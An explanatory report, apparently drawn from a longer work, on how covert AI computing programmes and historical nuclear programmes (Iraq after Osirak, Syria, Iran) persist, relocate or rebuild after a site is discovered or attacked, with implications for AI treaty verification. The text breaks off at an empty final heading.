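# How covert AI and computing programmes respond when one of their sites is discovered

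## Programmes, sites and what the loss of a site removes

A covert programme is an organised effort by a state or a company that hides its existence, purpose or scale from people who have a right to know or are trying to find out. The best-documented ones tried to build nuclear weapons. A covert AI programme would use large numbers of specialised chips to train or run AI models in breach of a treaty or an export control, or without a rival's knowledge. Outsiders would probably discover one building first. Whether the rest of the programme survives depends on what existed only in that building and how fast the owners could replace it.

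A programme can be secret from some audiences and known to others. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. A programme can also work in plain view and lie about what its machines do. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the example of a major AI company that claims to use $1 billion of compute (processing capacity) on weather simulations. Compute is undeclared when an agreement or a law requires owners to report chips or data centres and they fail to. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls this "dark compute".

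A site is one physical place that holds part of a programme's equipment or work, such as a data centre, a rented room in another company's data centre, or an office of engineers. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses a different unit, the cluster. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work jointly over a network. Two halls a thousand kilometres apart can therefore form one cluster, but police who raid one of them take only one site.

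The US and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks mentioned this (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Neither agreement limits how much AI either country builds, and Trump opposes global regulation of the technology. There are, however, detailed proposals for a limit. The proposal from Scher and Abecassis's group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban the largest training runs and put nearly all AI chips under inspection.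 In Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the two governments trace existing chips jointly. By its estimate, they would find 98.5% of them, leaving about 1.5% that a cheat could keep hidden (Astral Codex Ten, 2026, *Introducing Plan A*).

Export controls give people a reason to hide chips even without a treaty. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Some strategists would go further and have states threaten to sabotage a rival's data centres to deter it from racing to superintelligence. The MIRI draft also escalates from diplomacy and sanctions to unspecified measures to disrupt a project that refuses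 to stop. Such threats can deter a programme only if losing a site would set it back, and the literature on verification mostly doesn't cover what happens after a site is detected. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) ends its analysis at detection and lists the response among its limitations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) also leaves the response to future work.

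### Four outcomes

Disruption means any act that stops a site from working: seizure, closure, sabotage, a cyberattack or a military strike. Suppose a state hides computing capacity equal to that of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips (100,000 H100-equivalents) and then loses a site.

If a programme kept all its chips and backups at the site it lost, its leaders may decide that a second attempt is not worth making. The programme then ends, and the staff find other jobs.

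Persistence means that a programme carries on at its remaining sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres of 5,000 each. A raid on one data centre leaves 95,000 chips, and work continues if the software can run without the lost 5,000.

In a relocation, the programme moves equipment, people or work out of an exposed site. For example, a leak might warn the operators two days before a challenge inspection (a short-notice inspection of a suspected site). They could move the racks by lorry to a disused factory, and the inspectors would find cables and a bare floor.

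Reconstitution is slower because the programme has to rebuild lost capacity with new equipment. For example, an air strike might destroy the computing hall while the engineers live in another city and a ministry keeps a copy of the model in a vault. Eighteen months later, the same team could be training on chips that front companies bought for it.

Real cases will mix these. A programme can persist at small sites while it rebuilds a large one, and one that looks finished after a month may be back after three years, so any verdict needs a date. It also needs a rule for what counts as the same programme, and the sensible test is whether the same sponsor continues the same purpose. If a rival organisation takes over the customers of a broken one, the programme has ended even though the activity continues.

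An empty site is weak evidence for any of the four. In 2026 Indonesian police, at the FBI's request, searched the local subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. They found server racks but no AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). The racks had apparently never left their packaging, so the chips had probably never been at the site, although their absence could be mistaken for relocation.

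### What a programme consists of

Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a US congressional commission that China may want to steal American AI companies' model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), algorithms, chips, and tacit knowledge of how to train models. A thief can take some of these without the others, so a police raid can also seize some and leave the rest behind. The same is true of the less technical parts of a programme.

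| Part | Does seizing the site remove it? | Can a copy exist elsewhere? | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | No, only a second set | Weeks to months from a hidden stock or through smugglers; Scher and colleagues suggest a decade or more if neither chips nor chip factories remain |
| Power and cooling | Yes | No, but other buildings may have room | Months in an existing building, years for a large new one |
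| Weights | Only the copies on site | Yes, a perfect one | Minutes to hours from a backup; otherwise a whole new training run |
| Code and data | Only the copies on site | Yes | Hours to days from a backup; otherwise months or more |
| Skilled people | Only those whom police detain or an attack kills | No, though colleagues share much of the knowledge | Months to years |
| Suppliers | No, but records on site may expose them | Yes, if the programme uses several | Weeks for a new middleman, years for a new chip factory |
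| Money | Only what the owners spent on the site | Not applicable | Depends on the sponsor |
| Political backing | No | No | Can vanish in a day, or harden |

Apart from the ten-year figure these times are rough judgements, since nobody has watched a covert AI programme replace anything.

A seizure does the most damage when it takes chips, because the programme cannot make more in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and one firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines. Replacements therefore have to come from the existing stock or be diverted from new production. The existing stock is large. Public sources tie 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million would stay unaccounted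 for after further tracing. Replacements can also be older chips, since IFP, an American think tank, finds that older generations of AI chips have stayed in use for frontier training for roughly four years.

Better algorithms can make up for some of the lost hardware. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a programme that lost two thirds of its chips but had access to the new methods could a year later train a model as good as the one it had planned. Rivals with all their chips would also have advanced in that year, so the programme would still fall behind them.

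The more chips a programme has to move, the harder it is to find power for them. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, a site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. Some 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts, so the programme could plausibly move a site of that size into one of them. Putting all 100,000 chips in one place would take about 120 megawatts, and few buildings can offer that much to a tenant who wants to avoid questions.

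A programme's researchers may never have visited the site that houses its chips. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft to cover a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. In that arrangement, a raid on the site would catch technicians and guards but miss the researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI research, so a state that could find and question the right few hundred might do more lasting damage than one that seized the chips.

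Discovery of a site does not directly remove a programme's money or political backing. Whether they continue depends on how the sponsor interprets the discovery. A company's directors may face prosecution and stop, while a government may take its enemies' efforts to destroy the programme as evidence that it was right to pursue it.

### Copying weights and moving chips

The time it takes to copy a model over a network follows from its size and the speed of the link:

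seconds = (parameters × bytes per parameter × 8) ÷ bits per second

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. It fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a link of 10 gigabits per second can transfer it in a little over 13 minutes. A full snapshot of a training run in progress is several times larger and would take an hour or two over the same link.

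Copying a model takes far longer over a slow link. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) considers a data centre where inspectors have limited every hidden channel to a few kilobits per second. At 5 kilobits per second, a 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter (560 billion bits) would take 112 million seconds, or about three and a half years, to copy out. The trillion-parameter model would take 51 years. Plan A relies on the same effect to keep models inside its audited data centres. But these limits require inspectors on the premises, and a covert site has none before it is discovered, so the 13-minute figure is the relevant one for a hidden programme.

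If the first warning is an explosion, even 13 minutes is too long to make a copy, so the owners need to have made one beforehand. They have reasons to hesitate, since every extra copy is one more thing for a spy to steal, and a record of the transfer can raise linkage, the chance that evidence at one site leads investigators to another. Most owners would surely keep a backup anyway, because starting again would be expensive. Frontier training runs now approach $1 billion, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*.

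A programme that loses its chips but saves a copy of its model's weights can immediately run the model again on a small scale, but it loses most of its ability to train a successor. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, enough to hold and run the trillion-parameter model. They are far too slow to train its successor. The MIRI draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. At half their rated speed, sixteen H100s would need four years to perform 10^24 operations, while a site with 5,000 would need five days.

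The chips themselves have to travel by road, sea or air. A rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips can weigh more than 3,300 pounds, or 1.5 tonnes (Gettys, *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site*). Each rack holds 72 chips, so 5,000 chips would fill 70 racks and weigh over 100 tonnes. Hardware also carries serial numbers. When a Chinese firm pledged one of these racks as security for a loan of about $14 million, Bloomberg traced it to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*). The trace ended there because Gigabyte would not name the original buyer. The rack had still reached Shanghai, although Nvidia's chief executive had once argued that such racks were too big to smuggle.

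### What the evidence can show

Nobody has publicly documented the seizure of a secret frontier AI programme. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, so all the evidence is indirect.

Nuclear programmes are the closest comparison in their sponsors and stakes. They can show whether a government funds a programme again after an attack and whether its scientists stay. They are a poor guide to anything that can be copied, such as model weights. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that states declare the amount and location of their nuclear material and inspectors check the accounts. This works because a kilogram of uranium, like a chip, can be in only one place at a time, while copies of the same weights can be in many.

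Drug networks and online black markets have lost sites far more often, so patterns are easier to see. After a raid, however, the trade often recovers but the organisation does not. Unlike AI computing sites, drug laboratories also do not depend on parts from a single Taiwanese manufacturer.

Bitcoin miners moved computing hardware in bulk after China banned their business in 2021, so their case gives some idea of how fast operators can find new buildings and power for their machines. However, many of the miners moved openly to countries that welcomed them. Mining machines also exchange little data with one another, whereas chips that train a model together must do so constantly.

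Chip smugglers conceal the same kind of hardware that a covert AI programme would use. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) finds evidence for nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in China by the end of 2025, against a median estimate of 660,000 for the true total, so more than half of the estimated traffic has left no public trace. Intercepted shipments show how a programme buys chips but not how it responds to losing a data centre.

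Published models of hidden AI projects address AI programmes directly and quantitatively, but many of their numbers are judgements, and there was no AI case to check them against.

All the historical material is also subject to selection bias. Programmes that lost a site quietly, or moved before anyone came, never entered the record, and historians seldom study those that collapsed at the first raid. It is hard to say which omission is larger, so a survival rate calculated from the famous cases would mean very little.

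## Iraq's nuclear programme after the 1981 strike

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s bombed Osirak, a research reactor that French engineers were building at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre outside Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for an atomic bomb. A country can also build a bomb from uranium if it raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from the natural 0.7% to about 90%, a process called enrichment. Iraq spent most of the next decade secretly trying to enrich uranium, but it still had no bomb when the 1991 Gulf War stopped the work.

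### What the bombs destroyed

The raid lasted less than two minutes and wrecked the reactor before it had run (Reiter, *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*). A CIA assessment, *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), lists the containment vessel and control room among the losses and calls the raid a significant setback that had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Davis and Kay, who worked as inspectors in Iraq after the Gulf War, puts Iraq's loss at $750 million in hard currency.

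Much of Iraq's nuclear equipment and material survived the strike. Heat exchangers, pumps and generators were in good enough condition for Iraqi engineers to plan another reactor around them. A smaller French reactor and a Soviet one at Tuwaitha kept running. Iraq still had about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which France had delivered as reactor fuel in 1980 and international inspectors checked.

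The programme had about 400 scientists, by Reiter's figures, and the raid left that workforce largely intact. The programme also gained a leader, the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom Saddam Hussein had imprisoned in 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition. After the raid, Saddam released him, told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel, and had him back at work by September.

### From one reactor to many sites

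Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliged it to forgo nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear material. *Iraqi Inspections* (Kay, 1993) describes a debate in Baghdad after the raid about whether to leave the treaty. The scientists wanted to leave because the treaty had not protected their reactor, while the diplomats wanted to stay because leaving would draw attention. Saddam asked Jafar whether membership would hinder a secret programme, and Jafar said it would not. He was right for ten years, because the inspectors checked only the material that Iraq declared.

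Iraq first tried and failed to buy a replacement reactor. In 1985 it secretly began designing its own, but that project never got beyond theoretical studies. The enrichment work went further, largely because Jafar's team chose a method that suited a country with few willing suppliers.

The method was electromagnetic isotope separation. A machine called a separator gives uranium atoms an electric charge and fires them through a strong magnetic field, which bends their path. The lighter uranium-235 atoms curve slightly more sharply than the rest, so they can be collected separately. The United States had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb and later declassified much of the technology. Albright (1997) explains in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* that the main equipment was on no export control list, Iraqi workshops could make the prototypes,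 and a fault in one separator did not stop the others. For the largest parts, Iraq ordered rough iron castings from Europe and machined them at home. An AI programme that lost its chips could hardly turn to domestic production as Iraq did, because so few companies make AI chips.

Iraq also worked on gaseous diffusion, chemical enrichment, lasers and, from 1987, gas centrifuges. German experts helped extensively with the centrifuges. Research stayed at Tuwaitha at first. In April 1987 Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to build a production complex at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, with room for 90 separators. Builders buried its power lines to hide how much electricity it used. The site had no security fence because the army had closed off the surrounding area. According to Reiter, the KGB had taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise such plants, and to build them with walls that would blow away in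 an explosion and leave the frame standing.

Late in 1987 Iraq decided to build a copy of Tarmiya at Ash Sharqat, about 200 kilometres from Baghdad. According to Albright, the reason was that if an enemy destroyed one plant, the other might survive undetected. Iraq planned to start both at roughly the same time, but it could not train enough people for both, and Ash Sharqat had too little housing. By 1990 the plan was to finish Tarmiya first and keep Ash Sharqat on standby. Ash Sharqat would have offered only partial protection against a raid on Tarmiya that year, because its buildings were nearly finished but had no separators in them.

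Reiter estimates that the programme grew after the raid from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Davis and Kay put the cost at $5–10 billion and count 20,000 workers in addition to the 7,000 scientists. Kay later put the cost at $7–12 billion. This growth should not all be attributed to the raid, because the contract for Tarmiya came six years later and Iraq, by its own account, formally decided to build a weapon only in 1988.

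The money also bought little enriched uranium. In Tarmiya's best month, November 1990, its eight working separators produced about 150 grams enriched to 4%, roughly a twentieth of the planned output. Albright thinks the plant could not have made its first 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium before mid-1993, and would probably have taken a year or two longer. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its leaders lost patience and ordered a crash programme to make one bomb within six months from imported, highly enriched reactor fuel, which Iraq had held under inspection all along. This was its quickest route to a weapon, but the crash programme was several months behind schedule when the bombing began in January 1991.

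### Did the strike buy time?

Israel's former prime minister Ehud Barak has said that the raid delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. In what Reiter considers the most careful version of this case, Jeremy Tamsett argues that the raid forced Iraq off the plutonium route and onto enrichment, where it met supply and engineering problems that it could not solve in time. Kenneth Pollack, a former US official, adds that the delay needed to last only until 1991, because the war and the inspections then stopped the programme. The dates fit this argument, since Iraq had no bomb after spending ten years and billions of dollars on the harder route.

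Much turns on how soon Osirak could have supplied a weapon. The most compact bomb designs need about 5 kilograms of plutonium, and estimates of the reactor's yearly output vary enormously:

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| French officials | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israeli officials | 8 kg | 7½ months |
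| Tamsett | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

All these figures assume that nobody would have interfered, but somebody very probably would have. By Reiter's account, making enough plutonium for one weapon would have required moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times. French technicians worked at the reactor and filed daily reports. The extra fuel consumption would also have exposed the work, and France, as the supplier, could have stopped deliveries. France was also planning to switch to a fuel enriched to only 7%, which is less suited to making plutonium.

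Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, was less confident. He and other critics pointed out that Iraq had already kept inspectors out for a few months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid, and could use wartime blackouts to blind the cameras. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed on site during the 1980 episode and that the IAEA afterwards accounted for all the fuel. He adds that even with the plutonium, Iraq would probably not have had a bomb by 1991, because its engineers had not mastered the explosive lenses and other parts of the weapon. On the reactor itself, Reiter seems more credible than Tamsett, whose argument depends on both a very high output and very lax inspectors.

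The second half of the dispute is about how the raid affected Iraq's intentions. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and found that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Jafar similarly told inspectors that the raid had been a good catalyst and that the enrichment programme could not have gone ahead without it. In a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq never meant to make plutonium for bombs at Osirak, but wanted the experience in case it later acquired a more suitable reactor that nobody inspected.

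Jafar had a reason to tell that story, since it blamed Israel. Davis and Kay noticed a "we hadn't cheated yet" flavour in their talks with the programme's leaders. There is also evidence of earlier intent. In 1975 Saddam publicly called the reactor purchase the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon, and Iraqi scientists were studying enrichment before the raid. The war with Iran, which began in 1980, gave Saddam another reason to want a bomb. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, concluded that he wanted such weapons again mainly because he feared Iran, and that Israel was a secondary concern.

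There is fairly strong evidence that the raid led Iraq to start a large secret programme sooner, but the claim that Iraq would otherwise never have had one is much harder to support. Whether the raid delayed Iraq's progress towards a bomb depends on what Iraq would have done without it. If Iraq had stayed with an inspected French reactor, the raid achieved little. If it had used its experience at Osirak to build a hidden plutonium reactor during the 1980s, the raid may have set it back by years. Reiter doubts that Iraq could have finished such a reactor by 1991, given how little progress it made on the one it began. The raid clearly made the programme harder to monitor. Until June 1981, French engineers reported every day from its most important site, and afterwards no outsider had a comparable view.

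### How inspectors found the hidden sites

Coalition aircraft first hit Tarmiya by accident, when a pilot dropped leftover bombs there during the war. Kay recalls that analysts had dismissed the site because they saw no fence, anti-aircraft guns or power supply. Photographs taken two days after the bombing showed cranes pulling giant discs out of the damage and more than a hundred people at work. The coalition then destroyed the site in a large raid and did the same to Ash Sharqat, which had identical buildings. Copying Tarmiya's plans had made the second plant easier to build, but it also meant that anyone who knew one plant could recognise the other.

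The pilots did not know what the plants were for. Under the ceasefire, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare its nuclear facilities, but the list it submitted in April 1991 left out both plants, along with its centrifuge and weapon-design sites (FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* lists all the omissions). Iraqi crews buried equipment near Tuwaitha before the first inspectors arrived in May, and dug it up again as the team was leaving. In Kay and Sutterlin (2000), *Interview with David Kay*, Kay says it was luck that the American analyst who looked at the satellite pictures had studied a bombed site outside Baghdad during the war and recognised the shapes.

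During that same visit, a defector left Iraq and said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project. His testimony made it much easier for the inspectors to work out what Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat were. They still needed to find the equipment, and until then they had given at least six hours' notice of every visit. On 23 June they asked to enter a military camp at Abu Ghraib. Guards refused, and the inspectors photographed boxes through the fence and heard heavy machinery moving inside. When the guards let them in three days later, the camp was empty.

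On 28 June the team arrived without notice at another military compound, near Fallujah. Guards again kept the inspectors out of the main area but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove 30 kilometres round the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed it. Iraqi security men shot at and searched them but failed to get the film. The trucks were carrying parts of the separators' magnets, most of them from Tarmiya. A complete magnet weighed over 50 tons, so the operators could not move their equipment quickly or hide it from a satellite. Iraq declared its enrichment programmes on 7 July.

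Iraq still denied that it had tried to design a bomb. In September a team of 45 under Kay searched for the programme's records. Iraqi staff had removed nearly all paper from the research and production sites, but in Baghdad the team found weapon-design reports in one building and personnel and procurement files in another, across the street from hotels that inspectors had used for months. Iraqi forces held the team in a car park for four days before both sides agreed to copy the documents. About 70,000 pages went to Vienna. According to FAS, Iraqi officials had earlier taken back most of the first haul for about six hours and removed the papers on weapon design. The inspectors had kept enough to prove that Al Atheer, which Iraq called a materials centre, was for developing and producing nuclear weapons, and Iraq admitted this in October.

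Iraq continued to conceal where it had developed its centrifuges, and outsiders learned of the 1990 crash programme only in August 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected. Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 further pages of documents, 17 tonnes of special steel and enough carbon fibre for over 1,000 centrifuges.

### Why the programme ended in 1991

Iraq kept its nuclear experts and Saddam kept his nuclear ambitions after the Gulf War, just as they had after the raid on Osirak. The CIA told Congress in 1993 that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians. Iraq said many of the weapon teams had stayed together, in jobs that one inspector called "unreal career fields". Albright thinks Iraq probably tried to restart part of the work in the weeks after the war, until inspectors arrived.

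This time, Iraq had lost a war and had to accept terms that covered the whole country. Inspectors could demand entry anywhere, so a spare site no longer offered much protection. Under their supervision, Iraq demolished more than 50,000 square metres of floor space and destroyed or disabled over 1,900 pieces of equipment. By February 1994, the IAEA had removed all known weapon-usable material, including the fuel that the crash programme had relied on. Monitoring then made rebuilding risky, and sanctions restricted money and imports. The CIA estimated that Iraq could produce enough material for a bomb within five to seven years if inspections and sanctions both ended.

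Inspections stopped for a time in December 1998. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq's capability had been essentially gone since 1991 and that Saddam hoped to restore it once sanctions ended, although Albright had feared in 2002 that Iraq was making steady progress. Iraq's failure to rebuild while inspectors were away suggests that sanctions did much to restrain it, but Saddam may also have feared giving the United States a reason to attack.

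### Syria after al-Kibar

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. US officials said the following year that it was a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help. Syria denied this and cleared away the ruins. No replacement is publicly known.

The Belfer Center brief's general explanation for such cases is that a state with little nuclear infrastructure may decide that rebuilding costs too much, and may not find another supplier willing to sell it sensitive technology. Nobody would sell Iraq a new reactor either, but it got round this because it had hundreds of scientists who could take up a different method, engineers who could make the machines from ordinary industrial parts, and oil money to pay for years of slow progress. Syria was poorer and had a much smaller nuclear establishment, and if the US account is right, it depended on one foreign partner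 for the reactor. Without that partner, it had no obvious alternative.

This reading is plausible, but the Syrian record is too short to confirm it. Civil war broke out in 2011, three and a half years after the raid, and would have made any large secret project very difficult. Iraq took longer than that to show results. Its scientists first separated uranium in January 1986, four and a half years after Israel bombed Osirak.

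## Iran's enrichment programme after repeated exposure and attack

Over more than twenty years, Iran has had enrichment sites exposed and has lost equipment and buildings at them, but it has rebuilt or continued after nearly every setback. Its programme uses gas centrifuges, thin tubes that spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift to the wall and leave more uranium-235 near the middle. One centrifuge enriches uranium very little, so a plant connects them in cascades of about 170. Centrifuges are easier to hide than the giant magnets that exposed Iraq's programme, because they need much less space and power, and small workshops can make the parts. Iran has always said that it wants nuclear energy, not a bomb.

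| Event | What Iran lost | Recovery | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exiles reveal Natanz, 2002 | Secrecy | Enrichment stopped in 2003 and resumed in 2006 | Persistence at the same site |
| Inspectors ask to see Kalaye Electric, 2003 | Secrecy | Little or no delay | Relocation to Natanz |
| Lavizan-Shian comes under suspicion, 2003–04 | Buildings, which Iran demolished itself | Unclear | Relocation within Tehran |
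| Western leaders reveal Fordow, 2009 | Secrecy | First enrichment in late 2011 | Persistence at the same site |
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Months | Reconstitution at Natanz |
| Sabotage at Karaj, 2021 | A workshop for centrifuge parts | About seven months | Relocation to Isfahan, then repair |
| Strikes of June 2025 | Almost 22,000 centrifuges and the plants around them | None visible at the main plants | Repairs at a few sites, more tunnelling |
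| War from February 2026 | A heavy-water plant, weapons-related sites and staff | None visible at the main plants | More tunnelling |

### Discoveries without an attack

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was secretly building a nuclear site at Natanz. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003 and found a pilot plant nearing completion, beside underground halls meant for about 50,000 centrifuges. Iran lost no equipment as a result of the discovery. It declared the plant and continued work openly, apart from a pause it agreed with Britain, France and Germany in October 2003. American troops had invaded Iraq that spring, so the exposure of Natanz was probably not the only reason for the pause.

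Iran tried to hide what it had done at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran where it had tested centrifuges before moving the work to Natanz. It told inspectors that it had not used uranium there. The inspectors first saw the workshop in March 2003, but Iran did not let them take samples until August, after workers had refitted the rooms. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium gas between 1999 and 2002. The tests also accounted for 1.9 kilograms of gas missing from another laboratory's stock, which Iran had blamed on leaking valves.

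Some of the particles were highly enriched, and Iran said they had arrived on imported parts. Inspectors later matched most of them to components from Pakistan, where the scientist A. Q. Khan had run a black market in centrifuge technology. Samples from one refitted workshop therefore exposed false accounts at a second site and helped identify a foreign supplier.

Iran demolished the entire Lavizan-Shian military research site in Tehran. Satellite pictures show buildings there in August 2003 and bare ground by March 2004. Iran said it was returning the land to the city. Inspectors took soil and plant samples in June 2004 and found no nuclear material, but they noted that the demolition would have made any very hard to detect. Purchase records were more useful because they led inspectors to vacuum equipment at a university, and samples from that equipment contained particles of highly enriched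 uranium.

The staff of Lavizan-Shian moved to other premises and worked under a series of new names. Their current organisation, SPND (its Persian initials), reports to the leadership of the armed forces. US intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its organised weapons project in late 2003, so the move preserved a team of experts more than an active project.

Fordow, a plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom, was a backup for Natanz from early on. Iran told the IAEA that it wanted enrichment to continue if Natanz was bombed, and Iraq had justified building a copy of Tarmiya in the same way. Iran disclosed Fordow on 21 September 2009, apparently because it had realised that Western governments knew about it, and the American, British and French leaders announced the plant's existence four days later. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. The mountain still protected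 it after exposure, and Iran later moved its most sensitive enrichment work there from Natanz.

Iran had demolished buildings but kept the archive of its old weapons project. In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a Tehran warehouse and took the archive, about half a tonne of documents and discs. Its plans described Fordow as a factory for weapon-grade uranium. Israel also pointed inspectors to Turquzabad, a storage yard that Iran emptied in 2018 before they arrived. The inspectors found uranium particles there and at two other sites, Varamin and Marivan. The IAEA had investigated Iran's undeclared work from 2002 to 2015 and opened another major investigation in 2019, according to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025).

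### Sabotage from Stuxnet to Karaj

Stuxnet, a computer worm probably made by the United States and Israel, infected the control systems at Natanz. It made the centrifuges spin too fast and then slowed them almost to a halt, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that Albright heads, estimated in 2010 that the worm had broken about 1,000 of some 9,000 machines. IAEA cameras recorded technicians removing centrifuges and bringing in new ones. Iran replaced the broken machines within months, and the plant's output of low-enriched uranium kept rising in 2010.

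A 2015 agreement with six world powers took far more of Iran's centrifuges out of service than Stuxnet had. Iran cut the number installed from about 19,000 to about 6,000, stopped enriching at Fordow and let inspectors monitor its centrifuge workshops. But it kept most of the dismantled machines in storage, which made the cut easier to reverse. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in 2019.

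In July 2020 an explosion wrecked the hall at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso) attributes the explosion to Israeli sabotage. That year Iran announced it would put an assembly plant inside a mountain just to the south, now known as Pickaxe Mountain. The tunnels there were still not in operation in November 2025.

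Assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the head of SPND, in November 2020. Iran's parliament responded with a law that required the government to expand enrichment and limit inspections, and in February 2021 Iran shut inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops. In April saboteurs cut the power at Natanz, and within a week Iran was enriching uranium to 60% for the first time.

A drone hit the workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, in June 2021. By late January 2022 Iran had moved centrifuge manufacturing to Isfahan. Albright and colleagues report that it also repaired the Karaj workshop to make the parts that do not rotate, which left the programme with two workshops instead of one. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026) reports that a cage to stop drones appeared around one of the Isfahan buildings after the Karaj attack. The cage did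 not protect the building from the air strikes of June 2025, and the building was still in ruins in January 2026.

The move also happened as outsiders were losing track of production. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021) warned in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* that inspectors were becoming less able to detect the diversion of equipment to secret sites. In June 2022 Iran removed all the cameras the IAEA had installed under the 2015 agreement. The IAEA (2025) says it can never fully reconstruct how many centrifuges and rotors Iran made after that.

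### The strikes of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June with attacks on Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The strikes destroyed or disabled every installed centrifuge, almost 22,000 in all, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025). That was more than twice as many as Natanz had held at the time of Stuxnet. Iran also lost its plant at Isfahan for converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges need.

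Albright and colleagues studied satellite pictures five months later and saw almost no repairs at the enrichment plants, and Karaj was still covered in debris. At Natanz, Iranian crews had spread 19 cooling units around the grounds, presumably so that one raid could not destroy them all. A working plant would have needed these units, so their dispersal is good evidence that the halls were idle.

Recovery was quicker at sites linked to weapons research. Crews had cleared rubble and apparently salvaged equipment at at least three of them. Taleghan 2, a building at the Parchin military complex, was in ruins after an attack in autumn 2024 but looked nearly complete again about a year later. It contained a large cylindrical chamber that may be for testing explosives. Iran could evidently rebuild one specialised building in about a year, but an enrichment industry depends on far more imported equipment.

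### Why depth made attack more expensive

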